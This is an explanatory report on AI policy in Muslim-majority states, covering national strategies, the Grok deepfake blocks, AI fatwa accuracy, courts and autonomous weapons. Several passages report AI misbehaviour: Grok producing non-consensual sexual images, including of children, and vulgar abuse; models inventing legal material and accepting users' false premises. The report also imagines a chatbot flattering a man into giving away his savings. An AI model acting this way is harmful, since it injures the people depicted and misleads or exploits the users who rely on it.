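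### Egypt's second strategy

Egypt launched its second national AI strategy in January 2025, to run until 2030. It covers governance, technology, data, infrastructure, the business environment and skills. The National Council for Artificial Intelligence, set up by the government in 2019, coordinates the work. The strategy is not a statute, and the AI law that officials have promised was still in preparation in 2025. Companies' main binding duties came from other laws, including the 2020 data protection law.

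The Egyptian government's clearest ethical commitments on AI are in its 2023 guidelines, the Egyptian Charter for Responsible AI. One guideline gives people the right to know when they are dealing with an AI system instead of a person. A bank that gave its chatbot a human name and photograph would breach this principle, but the charter provides no penalty. The principle is common in secular guidance, and Egypt had already signed up to the OECD's AI principles in 2021.

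Egypt has two religious institutions that could easily have taken part in its AI strategy. The constitution makes al-Azhar the main authority on Islamic affairs, and Dar Al-Ifta has issued several fatwas on AI. There is no known link between those fatwas and the strategy. On current evidence, the strategy passes none of the tests. The promised AI law may be different, because the Supreme Constitutional Court can review legislation against the principles of sharia.

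### Iran's national document, sanctions and Qom

Iran's main AI text is a national document that the Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution approved in 2024. The council, which the president chairs, sets policy on culture, science and education. The document adopts the Leader's 2021 goal of making Iran one of the world's ten leading countries in AI. It sets aims for state bodies, but it isn't a code of conduct for companies.

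Responsibility for carrying it out has shifted. The government created a National AI Organisation in 2024, and President Masoud Pezeshkian's administration then gave much of the work to the vice presidency for science and technology. Members of parliament were debating a separate AI bill in 2025.

Iran's national document is the only text from the six countries that passes the second test, because religious scholars formally took part in approving it through the several clerics on the Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution. The council's documents usually appeal to Islamic values in general terms, which would be weak evidence on the first test. The goal of a top-ten ranking is not evidence on the third test, since the UAE and Turkey have similar ambitions without clerical approval.

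Sanctions have probably shaped Iranian AI more than theology has. American export controls keep Iran from buying advanced chips legally, and the leading American AI companies don't offer their services there. Iranian developers depend on smuggled or older chips and on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In March 2025 the government presented a prototype of a national AI platform, which it said would keep working if Iran lost its connection to the global internet.

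This isolation leaves Iran with less influence over foreign developers. It buys nothing openly from American AI companies, so it can't demand that they change a model's answers about Islam. Its officials can regulate domestic services or block foreign ones, but users can often reach the blocked services through a virtual private network.

Clerics in Qom, the centre of Shia learning in Iran, have used computers for decades. The Computer Research Center of Islamic Sciences there has digitised large collections of Islamic texts, which scholars can search for precedents. Mohammad Ghotbi, who heads a state-linked technology organisation in the city, told the Financial Times in 2023 that AI could help a senior cleric issue a fatwa in five hours instead of 50 days, though he did not expect machines to replace the clerics.

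Such tools affect how jurists work and may eventually make them better informed about AI, but they are not evidence that jurists' rulings have influenced the state's AI rules.

### What explains the differences?

| State | Islam in the constitution | Main AI text | Penalties for companies? | Tests of influence passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Secular state | AI law, 2025 | Yes, through other laws | New content only, narrowly |
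| Uzbekistan | Secular state | Amendments, 2026 | Yes, for unlawful data processing | None |
| Turkey | Secular state | Action plan, 2026 | No | None |
| Pakistan | State religion; laws must conform to Islam | National policy, 2025 | No | None |
| Egypt | State religion; sharia principles the main source of legislation | Second strategy, 2025 | No | None known |
| Iran | Islamic republic; clerics can block laws | National document, 2024 | No | Scholars took part; the rest unclear |

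The entries for Egypt and Iran describe the position in 2025, and either country may have changed its rules since.

Religion doesn't explain well which of these states have binding AI laws. The two that do are secular, but so is Turkey, which has none. The UAE has an official religion and passed a binding law for its federal bodies. Formal ties to Islam don't predict the content of the rules either, since Pakistan's ethical objectives could appear in a secular country's policy with few changes.

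One reason may be that religious review usually applies to laws. Pakistan's Federal Shariat Court can strike down a statute, but it has little to review in a cabinet policy. Iran's Guardian Council checks bills from parliament, and the national AI document did not go through parliament. Governments can avoid religious review by issuing plans instead of laws, though there is no evidence that any of them did so for that reason. They may have found a plan quicker to write.

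Differences in income don't explain which countries have passed AI laws. Kazakhstan and Turkey have similar incomes per person, as do Uzbekistan and Egypt, yet only one country in each pair has a binding AI law. The much richer Gulf states have also mostly avoided general AI statutes. Income may still explain what governments can afford to promise. Turkey's plan aims for at least $10 billion of mostly private investment in AI and data centres, while Pakistan's relies on a share of an existing research fund.

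Trade and foreign ties explain the content of AI rules better than their timing. Turkey has been in a customs union with the EU since the mid-1990s, and its plan names the EU's approach. Turkey also wants three export markets to recognise its technology tests, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye targets 5 global AI deals by 2027*, and Turkish companies will find it easier to get that recognition if Turkey's rules resemble those of their customers. But Turkey, which has the closest ties to the EU of the countries in this section, still has no AI law, while Kazakhstan adopted several EU-style bans without being in the EU's market.

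China is a major trading partner of Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Pakistan and Iran, but its influence is harder to find in the texts. Kazakhstan's requirement for both visible and machine-readable labels resembles Chinese rules from 2025, but the EU's AI Act also requires machine-readable marks and the disclosure of deepfakes. Kazakhstan's drafters could have taken the idea from either.

The type of regime mainly affects how fast a country can pass an AI law. Powerful presidents in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan could get one through parliament quickly once they wanted one. The presidents of Turkey and Egypt also dominate lawmaking but had not done so, so presidential power alone was not enough to produce fast legislation.

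Legal habit may be part of the explanation. Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan inherited the Soviet practice of writing a separate statute for each field, and both already had "informatization" laws to which they could connect AI rules. Kyrgyzstan, another Muslim-majority former Soviet republic, also included AI in a digital code it adopted in 2025. But this explanation is based on countries that legislated early, so it needs to be tested on others, such as Azerbaijan and Tajikistan.

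The cases therefore suggest that foreign regulatory models best explain what the rules contain, and that legal habit combined with strong presidents best explains how early they appeared. This conclusion is weak because there are only six countries. Even if religion, income, trade ties and regime type each had only two possible values, there would be 16 combinations, and six countries can fill at most six. The countries also copy from the same UNESCO, OECD and EU texts, so they are not independent cases.

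An AI statute in Pakistan would show more clearly than another action plan whether the country's constitutional commitment to Islam affects its AI rules. The Council of Islamic Ideology could comment on the bill and the Federal Shariat Court could review the law, and the evidence would be whether either objected.

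## Honour, decency and insult to religion

Rules on what AI may depict and say may be a good place to look for a distinct Islamic position, because jurists have written about slander, modesty and blasphemy for more than a thousand years. Governments have also enforced rules in this area, most visibly against Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X.

### What honour covers

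The Arabic word *ird* covers a person's reputation, dignity and sexual honour. The Quran prescribes punishment for anyone who accuses a chaste woman of unlawful sex without producing four witnesses (24:4). It also condemns backbiting (49:12), which the Prophet defined as saying something true about a person that they would dislike. He called it slander if the statement was false.

Defamation law usually protects people only against false statements, and privacy law mainly protects their real personal information. Suppose a student uses AI to turn a classmate's public profile photo into a nude image. The classmate may be able to sue for defamation if he passes the image off as real, but her claim is much weaker if he labels it as AI-made, because nobody then believes anything false about her. A privacy claim is also uncertain, since her photo was already public and the body is not hers. The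 protection of honour covers both versions, because the image humiliates her whether or not anyone believes it.

The same principle can also restrict truthful speech. On its own, the ban on backbiting would stop an employee from telling colleagues that their manager harasses women. Jurists therefore allow exceptions, such as complaining of an injustice or warning others of a danger.

### A deepfake framework and its gaps

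Informatics researchers at an Islamic state university in Bandung, Indonesia, built a policy framework on the protection of honour in *Preventing AI Deepfake Abuse*. They began with 44 publications, read 15 in full and kept ten, all from 2024 and 2025. From the themes in these ten they derived three proposals:

- Indonesia should amend its law on electronic information and transactions to recognise damage to reputation and mental health, and help victims get fakes erased.
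- Developers should submit generative models to ethical audits and put permanent watermarks on their output.
- Schools should teach students to verify what they see before sharing it, a duty the Quran calls *tabayyun*.

The researchers report a consensus among the publications they reviewed that Western AI ethics cannot deal with the moral causes of deepfake abuse. But they chose those publications partly for discussing Islamic values, which made such a consensus likely.

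The second proposal would do little for the student's classmate. The audits mainly test for bias, so a model that made fake nude images of everyone equally could pass. A watermark would prove that the image of her was fake, but the image would be just as humiliating. The first proposal would help her more, although a secular parliament could adopt it without mentioning the aims of Islamic law.

The researchers acknowledge that their framework is conceptual and untested. They have not used it to audit a model, or measured whether lessons in verification lead students to share fewer fakes. They also expect multinational companies to resist an Islamic audit, and warn that protecting honour could turn into censorship.

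### Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photo of a real person and tell it to remove the clothes. Grok produced at least 23,000 sexual images of children, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

Indonesia blocked access to Grok on 10 January 2026. Its communications ministry relied on Article 9 of a 2020 regulation, which requires online services to keep prohibited content off their systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok*. The ministry called non-consensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a ministry official also cited privacy, people's rights over their own image and harm to reputation.

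Malaysia's communications regulator temporarily restricted access to Grok a day later. It had sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January under section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission issued temporary access restriction against Grok*. X's replies focused on letting users report harmful images, and the regulator objected that this ignored risks in the tool's design, Bernama reported. Because a victim can report an image only after someone has made it, the objection resembles the doctrine of blocking the means, though the regulator did not cite Islamic law.

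According to DW, X announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. X also stopped users from generating such images in places where they are illegal, which leaves people with less protection where the law is weaker.

Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, two days after officials met X's representatives, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Communications and Multimedia Commission lifted temporary restriction on access to Grok application*. Indonesia announced on 2 February that Grok could return conditionally, after X had promised in writing to strengthen its safeguards. The ministry planned to keep testing the safeguards and threatened to block Grok again if violations continued, according to VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law, Komdigi Normalizes Grok*.

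### Did religion explain the blocks?

In *Grok*, a commentary from a Singapore research institute, Sagun Trajano (2026) argues that it did not. The mostly Catholic Philippines announced its own ban on 15 January, while other conservative religious societies with similar problems did nothing as forceful. All three governments had blocked pornography and gambling sites before, so they had the legal powers and technical means to act quickly.

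She explains the speed of the blocks well but separates safety from morality too neatly. Indonesia and Malaysia both have strict rules against online pornography (Fortune, 2026), and these rules partly reflect religious morality. The Malaysian regulator complained of "obscene" and "indecent" images as well as non-consensual ones.

Decency standards can condemn an image even when the person shown consented to it. If a woman used Grok to make a nude picture of herself and posted it, nobody would have violated her dignity as human rights law protects it. Malaysian officials could still treat the picture as obscene, and most Muslim jurists would forbid it as immodest. Conservative Christians might agree with them. The January orders concerned images of people who had not consented, and a secular government could have acted against those images for the same reasons.

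Several did act, though more slowly. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. By October it was moving towards a decision on whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The same report cites a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images when users told it that the people shown had not consented.

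The European Union added a ban on "nudification" tools to its AI Act. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) explains that it covers both systems built to make nudified images and systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent them. The requirement for such measures makes the law preventive, although the Bandung researchers thought Western rules were not. Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's negotiators, objected to tools meant for "humiliating, degrading and objectifying" people, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. His objection is close to the idea of protecting honour, without its religious basis.

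The EU's separate investigation of Grok under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, was still open in early December. Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports did not mention Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item".

The Southeast Asian blocks on Grok won promises from X within weeks but also cut off lawful users. The European procedures are fairer to those users but leave victims waiting much longer. Malaysia's planned AI bill is meant to add preventive measures to existing laws against deepfakes, according to The Star's *Proposed AI Governance Bill to curb deepfakes and synthetic content, says Gobind* (2026).

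### Turkey's case against Grok

Turkey had acted against Grok six months earlier over its text replies. On 6 July 2025 xAI announced a change to Grok's standing instructions that reportedly allowed politically incorrect claims if Grok could support them with arguments. Turkish users then asked it about political and religious figures, and it replied with vulgar abuse. The Ankara prosecutor complained of offensive statements about "Atatürk, our President, and our Prophet", according to Bianet's *Turkish court orders ban on Grok over profane responses*.

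On 9 July an Ankara court ordered about 50 of Grok's posts blocked, but the chatbot stayed available. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) calls this the first official censorship of Grok anywhere. Prosecutors also opened an investigation under laws that criminalise insulting state figures and religious beliefs, which carry up to four years in prison, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey bans content of X's AI chatbot Grok amid criminal probe*. xAI replied that it had taken steps to stop hate speech before Grok posts it.

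The July order cited national security. A second order in September cited the same grounds and blocked Grok's whole X account under Article 8/A of Turkey's internet law, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account, citing national security*.

Turkey's secular constitution bars officials from basing such orders on religion. They can still protect believers' feelings, and in this case they also protected the reputation of Atatürk, the republic's founder. The case is weak evidence of Islamic influence, because a rule drawn from Islamic law would have no reason to treat an insult to Atatürk as seriously as an insult to the Prophet.

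### The academy's condition on insulting religion

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy permits AI on the condition that it "must not insult or abuse beliefs, religions or religious symbols". This condition is more clearly religious than anything in the Grok orders. It has a basis in the Quran, although the academy does not cite one. Verse 6:108 tells Muslims not to insult the gods of others, in case they insult God in return. Jurists often quote the verse to support the doctrine of blocking the means. The verse also helps explain why the condition protects every religion.

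The academy does not define an insult, and three kinds of request to a chatbot show why a definition matters.

A user might ask an AI model for a satirical sketch about a preacher who sells miracle water to the sick. The sketch mocks a fraud, and a devout Muslim might enjoy it, but the preacher's followers could call it an insult to their beliefs. Pictures are even harder to judge. In June 2025 Turkish police detained staff of the magazine LeMan over a cartoon of two men named Muhammad and Moses greeting each other above a bombed city. The magazine replied that its Muhammad was an ordinary Muslim killed in the bombing, not the Prophet. An image generator could not reliably settle such a dispute in advance. A rule against any picture of the Prophet would be easier to apply, but it would stop a history teacher from recreating a medieval Persian manuscript painting of him.

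**Academic criticism.** A student might ask an AI system for the best arguments that later Muslims invented many of the sayings attributed to the Prophet. The answer may upset believers, yet Muslim scholars have themselves rejected thousands of sayings as forgeries. The academy's phrase "insult or abuse" suggests that it objects to contempt, in which case a calm answer is lawful whatever it concludes. Governments may go further and restrict content even when it is respectful. FIRE reports that a Turkish law lets the Presidency of Religious Affairs ban Quran translations, including online ones, that do not match "the basic characteristics of Islam", and a respectful AI translation could fail that test.

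**Minority sects.** A user might ask a chatbot whether Ahmadis are Muslims. Ahmadis believe they are, but most Muslims disagree because of the status Ahmadis give their nineteenth-century founder. Pakistan makes it a crime for Ahmadis to call themselves Muslims, and the academy itself ruled in 1985 that they are outside Islam. A chatbot that repeated this ruling as fact would insult Ahmadis' beliefs, which the condition also protects if it covers all beliefs. Contradicting the ruling would offend many Sunnis. The safest answer is to report who holds which view, but in Pakistan even that could cause legal trouble.

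### The free-expression objection

Critics argue that rights belong to people rather than beliefs, so the law should punish threats and incitement against believers but allow ridicule of their beliefs. The UN Human Rights Committee similarly found in 2011 that blasphemy laws are incompatible with the main treaty on civil rights except where they target incitement to hatred or violence. Critics also point to how governments use such laws. Turkey blocked more than 311,000 websites in 2024, according to figures cited by the Stockholm Center for Freedom. Global Voices describes how a journalist was fined for insulting the president and argues that such laws discourage dissent.

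A defender of the academy's condition can reply that a chatbot is a product with no right to free speech, and that users would remain free to write their own satire. One careless change to Grok's instructions also produced abuse for a huge audience, which no single cartoonist could do. xAI removed posts and promised to block hate speech, so it also accepted limits on what its chatbot could say.

This reply justifies stopping a chatbot from producing abuse unprompted. It is a much weaker reason to refuse requests for satire or criticism, because users have a right to seek information and increasingly rely on chatbots to write. The condition therefore works better as guidance for developers than as a statute. Officials enforcing a statute would have to decide what counts as an insult, and the Turkish prosecutor listed the president alongside the Prophet.

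### Models built for local values

Some governments prefer supporting domestic chatbots to correcting foreign ones. The Emirati model Jais is one example. Qatar has supported Fanar, which a research institute at Hamad Bin Khalifa University developed. Saudi Arabia's SDAIA developed ALLaM, and the state-backed company Humain launched a chatbot based on it in August 2025. In the same month, the private Malaysian company YTL launched ILMU, which it developed with the public Universiti Malaya.

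Developers can adapt a model to local values by training it on more Arabic or Malay text, rewarding it for answers that local reviewers prefer, or filtering its output. A filter can stop a model from insulting the Prophet without teaching it any Islamic law. Fanar also has a separate system for religious questions, which retrieves passages from Islamic sources before it answers.

Tests suggest that local models have been weaker on Islamic law than the best foreign ones. *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (Bouchekif et al., 2025) tested seven models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about inheritance. In a simple case, a man leaves a wife and a son, and the wife receives an eighth of the estate and the son the rest. Harder cases involve many relatives, some of whom exclude others from inheriting. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 scored above 90%, while the Arabic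 models ALLaM and Fanar scored below 50%. The foreign models' greater size and reasoning training probably explain much of the gap. Newer Arabic models may do better, and the study did not test a Malay one.

Training a model on Arabic text does not guarantee that it will reflect local values either. *Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous et al., 2024) tested whether models completed Arabic sentences with names, foods and drinks that suited an Arab setting. Even models trained only on Arabic were biased towards Western answers, perhaps because Arabic websites often discuss Western culture.

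Kadous and Olsen's one-page guide suggests a cheaper way to change a model's manner. A government that mainly wants respectful answers could ask foreign developers to give their models better instructions, and spend its own money on collections of legal texts.

A national model would also give officials more control over disputed answers. In Turkey, a free-speech group could obtain and publish the order against Grok's account. But if a state-backed developer trained its model never to describe Ahmadis as Muslims, there might be no order to publish, and users would not know that anyone had made that choice.

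## Which decisions may be left to a machine

Developers can change what a chatbot says about Islam, but a believer may still need to ask a scholar before acting on its answer. Judges, ministers and soldiers who use AI also face the question of whether they may act on its output alone. Many Muslim jurists and officials insist that a human must make certain decisions.

In this debate, "autonomous" can describe a person who runs her own life for reasons she accepts or a system that acts without a human approving each action. An automatic door is autonomous only in the second sense, because it has no reasons of its own. A chatbot that flatters a lonely man into giving away his savings undermines his autonomy in the first sense, even though he makes every payment himself.

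Islamic law places duties on people who have reason and maturity, a status jurists call taklif. A machine does not gain this status by acting unsupervised for years. But its lack of taklif does not show that people must supervise it, since a lift also lacks taklif and runs without an official approving each journey. Jurists therefore need a further reason to require a human for some decisions.

### Why jurists want a human mufti

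Suppose a husband tells his wife three times during a quarrel that he divorces her, and the next morning asks a mufti whether they are still married. Most classical Sunni jurists counted this as three divorces, which would bar him from remarrying her until she had married another man and that marriage had ended. The fourteenth-century jurist Ibn Taymiyya counted it as one, so the husband could take her back. Before answering, the mufti would ask exactly what the husband said, how angry he was and whether he had divorced her before.

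Software could gather the relevant verses and each school's opinion in seconds. In Universiti Malaysia Kelantan's *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas*, fiqh scholar Nurul Iman Mohd Zain approves of this kind of help but argues that AI may not take over the mufti's role. A mufti must have mastered Islamic law and its methods, must fit the ruling to the community's circumstances, and must have integrity, humility and caution.

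Official fatwa bodies take a similar view. The August 2025 conference in Cairo recommended teaching muftis to use AI and building AI tools for fatwa work, with specialists still leading ijtihad, according to Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta. In Al-Ahram Weekly's *Religious guidance in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025), Egypt's Grand Mufti had already supported using AI in fatwa work. The conference also wanted to warn the public about AI applications "not subject to review and evaluation". This wording leaves open whether people could rely on an application that scholars had reviewed.

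### How accurate are AI-generated rulings?

Language models' accuracy on Islamic law depends heavily on the kind of question. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025) tested models on rulings from each of the four main Sunni schools. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the most accurate, but it answered only 46% of the questions correctly in English and 28% in Arabic, according to *IslamicLegalBench*. It did better on the Hanafi school (56%) than on the Maliki (37%). The best models in *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* did much better on inheritance, where fixed rules determine each heir's share.

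In *IslamicLegalBench*, Elmahjub and colleagues found that models did worse on tasks that human experts consider moderately hard, such as listing the conditions of a contract, than on complex reasoning. Listing conditions requires exact knowledge of a text, and models invented material in up to 73% of cases. On the complex tasks, they could write long, general arguments that looked competent without knowing the texts precisely.

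Citations are a weakness too. In *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?*, Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues (2025) used AI agents to score Islamic articles written by three systems and check the articles' citations. GPT-4o scored highest, slightly ahead of the Islamic assistant Ansari and well ahead of Qatar's Fanar, but none of the three was reliably accurate.

Scoring is also difficult because muftis disagree. In *SAHM* (2026), an AI judge compares each answer with one reference fatwa and gives up to four of ten points for matching its ruling and key justification. If the reference fatwa followed Ibn Taymiyya on triple divorce, a model that correctly gave the majority view would lose most of those four points.

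Newer models would probably score higher, since several of those tested date from 2024 and early 2025. The studies also compare models with reference answers rather than with working muftis, who make mistakes too. The results therefore don't show whether the husband would get a better answer from a chatbot or his local mosque.

### What if the machine were better than most muftis?

If a future system gave correct rulings more often than most muftis do, the argument from knowledge would favour the machine. AbuTaleb and colleagues' worry about mistaken guidance would also favour it, because most muftis would be wrong more often.

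Jurists could still worry about how errors spread. If 500 muftis each make different mistakes, one may correct another, but a single system that has the rules of triple divorce wrong will give the same wrong answer to every couple who asks. The Cairo conference similarly urged more deliberation because digital fatwas spread quickly and widely. This is a reason to use several independently built systems and to audit them, but it does not require a mufti to write each answer.

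Knowing the questioner's situation is partly a practical problem. According to one report, the Prophet allowed an old man to kiss his wife while fasting but told a young man not to. A chatbot could ask the user's age. In another report, Ibn Abbas, a companion of the Prophet, told a man that murderers cannot repent, because the man looked angry and Ibn Abbas suspected that he was planning to kill someone. A chatbot that received only the typed question would miss the man's anger, as would a mufti who answered by letter or through a website.

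A more serious fault of current models is that they often accept users' false assumptions. The husband might ask how soon his wife can marry someone else, assuming that the marriage is over. A good mufti would question that first. In *IslamicLegalBench*, six of the nine models accepted false premises more than 40% of the time, and the worst did so 86% of the time. Showing the models sample answers beforehand made the problem slightly worse. Developers may be able to fix this fault, so it is a strong objection to current models but not to every possible machine.

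Even some of the character traits that jurists demand can be tested, such as willingness to admit ignorance. Malik, the founder of one of the Sunni schools, was famous for answering "I don't know". In the *Sacred or Synthetic?* experiments, Google's Gemini declined about 90% of questions when it could abstain, and got about 1% wrong. That is cautious, but a mufti who declined so often would be of little use to the people who consult him.

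Even if a machine's rulings are accurate, it cannot bear moral responsibility for them as a mufti does. A mufti expects to answer to God for what he tells the person who consults him. The thirteenth-century jurist al-Nawawi required a mufti to be a trustworthy adult Muslim of sound mind as well as a learned one.

A plausible reply is that believers may read a ruling in a book, which cannot answer to God either, and that most Sunni jurists let people follow a scholar who has died. A chatbot that accurately reports what scholars have said could be treated like a book. The comparison works for triple divorce, which jurists have discussed for centuries, but not for a new question on which the system must compose its own ruling. Most Twelver Shia jurists would probably resist the comparison more, since they do not let a believer start following a dead jurist.

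Dar Al-Ifta could instead test a system, approve it and accept responsibility for its answers. Whether this would be enough depends on whether someone must take responsibility for each ruling or only for the system. A jurist who thinks responsibility for the system is enough could allow it to replace most of the muftis who answer routine questions. Nurul Iman's argument requires someone to take responsibility for each ruling, because she wants scholars to remain at the centre of every decision.

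### Judges and courts

A fatwa on whether a husband's words divorced his wife is only advice to him. If she disputes what he said, a court must decide whether they are still married, and its judgment binds them both. The researchers at the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's Doha session agreed that a machine must not judge such a case, although the academy's resolution left this out.

Classical jurists required judges to have taklif (legal and moral responsibility) and good character. They also had a religious reason to care about more than the correct verdict. A well-known saying of the Prophet condemns a judge who decides in ignorance, with no exception for one who happens to be right. The Prophet also said that he judged by what he heard, and that a litigant who won another person's property through eloquence was taking a piece of hellfire. A judge can therefore reach a wrong verdict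 without doing wrong. A more accurate machine would reduce such errors, but it would not meet the jurists' requirement that a responsible person weigh the evidence.

Gulf courts allow AI or automation in some steps before and after a judgment. In 2023, the courts of the Dubai International Financial Centre issued guidance asking parties to disclose early any plan to use AI-generated material and to check that material for accuracy. Those courts work in English under common-law rules, so the guidance is weak evidence of an Islamic approach. In Saudi Arabia, the justice ministry opened a virtual enforcement court in 2022 to automate steps in carrying out judgments and other enforceable documents. We found no report of a Gulf court letting AI decide a contested case.

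A rule that reserves only the verdict for humans would not protect people from errors in enforcement, which seems safer to automate because a judge has already settled who owes what. If a husband owes maintenance, software can freeze the money in his account without deciding anything about the marriage. But it could also freeze the account of another man with the same name, or of a husband who has already paid in cash.

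### AI in Emirati lawmaking

The United Arab Emirates has gone further with AI in lawmaking than in its courts. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office within the cabinet's General Secretariat. The office runs a system that follows legislation abroad and looks for gaps and inconsistencies in Emirati law, according to the Dubai Media Office. The government expects the system to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%.

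According to Pinsent Masons, the UAE government's white paper describes a process in which officials set the parameters, AI helps to draft a law and people review the draft. Once the law is in force, the system measures its effects against chosen targets, and policymakers may use the results to issue guidance or adjust the law. This gives AI a more limited role than some coverage suggested, which was that it would write the country's laws by itself. *AI-Generated Law Isn't Necessarily a Terrible Idea*, published on Schneier on Security, places the UAE among several countries that already use AI to write legislation.

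In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, Dubai's ruler and the UAE's prime minister, announced a second system. The National Artificial Intelligence System was to become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026, and of the boards of federal bodies and state-owned companies. It would analyse decisions as ministers and directors made them and give technical advice. In January 2026 Maryam Al Hammadi, the cabinet's secretary-general, said that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human" (UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026)).

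Human authority could still weaken in practice. Suppose the drafting system proposes that the law treat a triple divorce as a single divorce, as Egypt's has since 1929, because this would reduce family cases. The system can measure the caseload but not whether God regards a couple as married. The officials who made caseload the target would already have decided the law's purpose, and ministers who received hundreds of well-drafted amendments might not notice that this decision had been made. Faster drafting would also give jurists and the public less time to object.

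Islamic tradition values consultation, which the Quran praises (42:38), so asking a machine for analysis raises no obvious problem. But according to a saying of the Prophet, an adviser holds a trust. A human adviser can betray that trust, while software can only be wrong or follow someone else's dishonest instructions. A jurist might therefore accept the system as a reference work for ministers but object to calling it a "member" of the cabinet. No fatwa on the question has turned up.

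### Weapons that choose their own targets

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without a human approving each strike. In September 2026, a group of government experts in Geneva agreed on a working description of such weapons. According to a machine-made United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained that the description depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. If soldiers identify a particular tank formation and send a weapon against it, the weapon does not count as selecting its target, but it does if they send it to attack tanks and let it select which ones.

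Islamic rules of war require fighters to distinguish between combatants and others. The Quran tells Muslims to fight those who fight them and not to transgress (2:190), and the Prophet forbade killing women and children. Scholars could use these rules to condemn a weapon that cannot make this distinction. But the requirement concerns results, so it would favour a machine that made the distinction better than soldiers do.

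Even then, a lower error rate might not mean fewer deaths. Suppose soldiers mistakenly kill a civilian in 5% of strikes and an autonomous drone does so in 1%. If commanders order 100 strikes with soldiers but 1,000 with cheap drones, civilian deaths double from five to ten. A jurist could therefore invoke the doctrine of blocking the means against the drones, even though each strike would be safer.

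Another argument against autonomous weapons concerns intention. The Prophet said that actions are judged by intentions, and a machine has none. The commander who launches the weapon has intentions, but does not choose the person it later selects. Many classical jurists, however, allowed armies to hurl stones into a fortified city with siege engines, even though the crew could not choose whom the stones would hit. If that was lawful, the lack of an intention towards each victim cannot be enough to forbid autonomous weapons. Opponents can answer that jurists accepted siege engines out of military necessity, which a modern army with other weapons would find harder to claim.

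In one story, Usama ibn Zayd, one of the Prophet's companions, killed a man in battle who had just declared his faith in God, because he thought the man said it only to save his life. The Prophet asked whether Usama had opened the man's heart to see whether he meant it. One lesson is that fighters must accept outward signs of surrender instead of guessing at motives. A machine might follow that rule more consistently than a frightened soldier, if it could recognise every way people surrender. But it could not feel mercy or refuse an order it found shameful.

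No ruling on autonomous weapons from a major council of jurists has turned up. The academy's condition on security does not single them out.

### How Muslim-majority states have voted

Pakistan was the first country to call for a ban on autonomous weapons, in 2013. It now wants a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that would prohibit some systems and regulate others, and has submitted its own proposal (Pakistan's UN mission in Geneva, *Statement by Pakistan on Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons*). It has also urged a "handful of states" to stop opposing negotiations (Associated Press of Pakistan, *Pakistan pushes for talks for regulating autonomous weapons systems*). Pakistan bases its case on international humanitarian law and regional security. In September 2025, Defence Minister Khawaja Muhammad Asif told the Security Council that the UN Charter and international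 law must govern military AI (Arab News, *Pakistan urges UN governance of military AI*, 2025).

Egypt's representative said in 2023 that algorithms must never have full control over decisions to kill or harm people, Computer Weekly reported.

Other states have been more reluctant. In 2023 Iran, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the UAE abstained on a UN General Assembly resolution that mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and write a report. Mali, which also has a Muslim majority, voted against it (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) records that the next year's resolution passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Bahrain voted for it. Iran, Saudi Arabia and Turkey abstained again, but Human Rights Watch no longer listed the UAE among the abstainers. In 2025 Iran and Saudi Arabia also abstained on a broader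 resolution about military AI, which 167 states supported (United Nations).

According to the United Nations transcript of the September 2026 meeting, Turkey's delegate said that references to human control created no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct control of a weapon. Turkey also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. It wanted to keep autonomous functions that operate within limits a human has approved in advance.

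Turkey has a commercial and military interest in this reading. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone, which could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a drone had killed anyone without a human choosing the target, and the manufacturer says an operator makes that choice. Human Rights Watch names Turkey and Iran among the states investing heavily in autonomous weapons. Iran's best-known attack drone, the Shahed-136, mainly flies to coordinates set before launch, so most versions would probably fall outside the Geneva description. The UAE's state-owned arms group, EDGE, makes loitering munitions, which circle an area before they strike.

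Military interests explain these votes better than religion does. Secular Turkey abstained, and so did Iran, where clerics can block laws. Austria, Brazil and Mexico support Pakistan's demand for a treaty. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that Algeria, on behalf of the African parties to the convention, called for negotiations. Some of those parties have Christian majorities.

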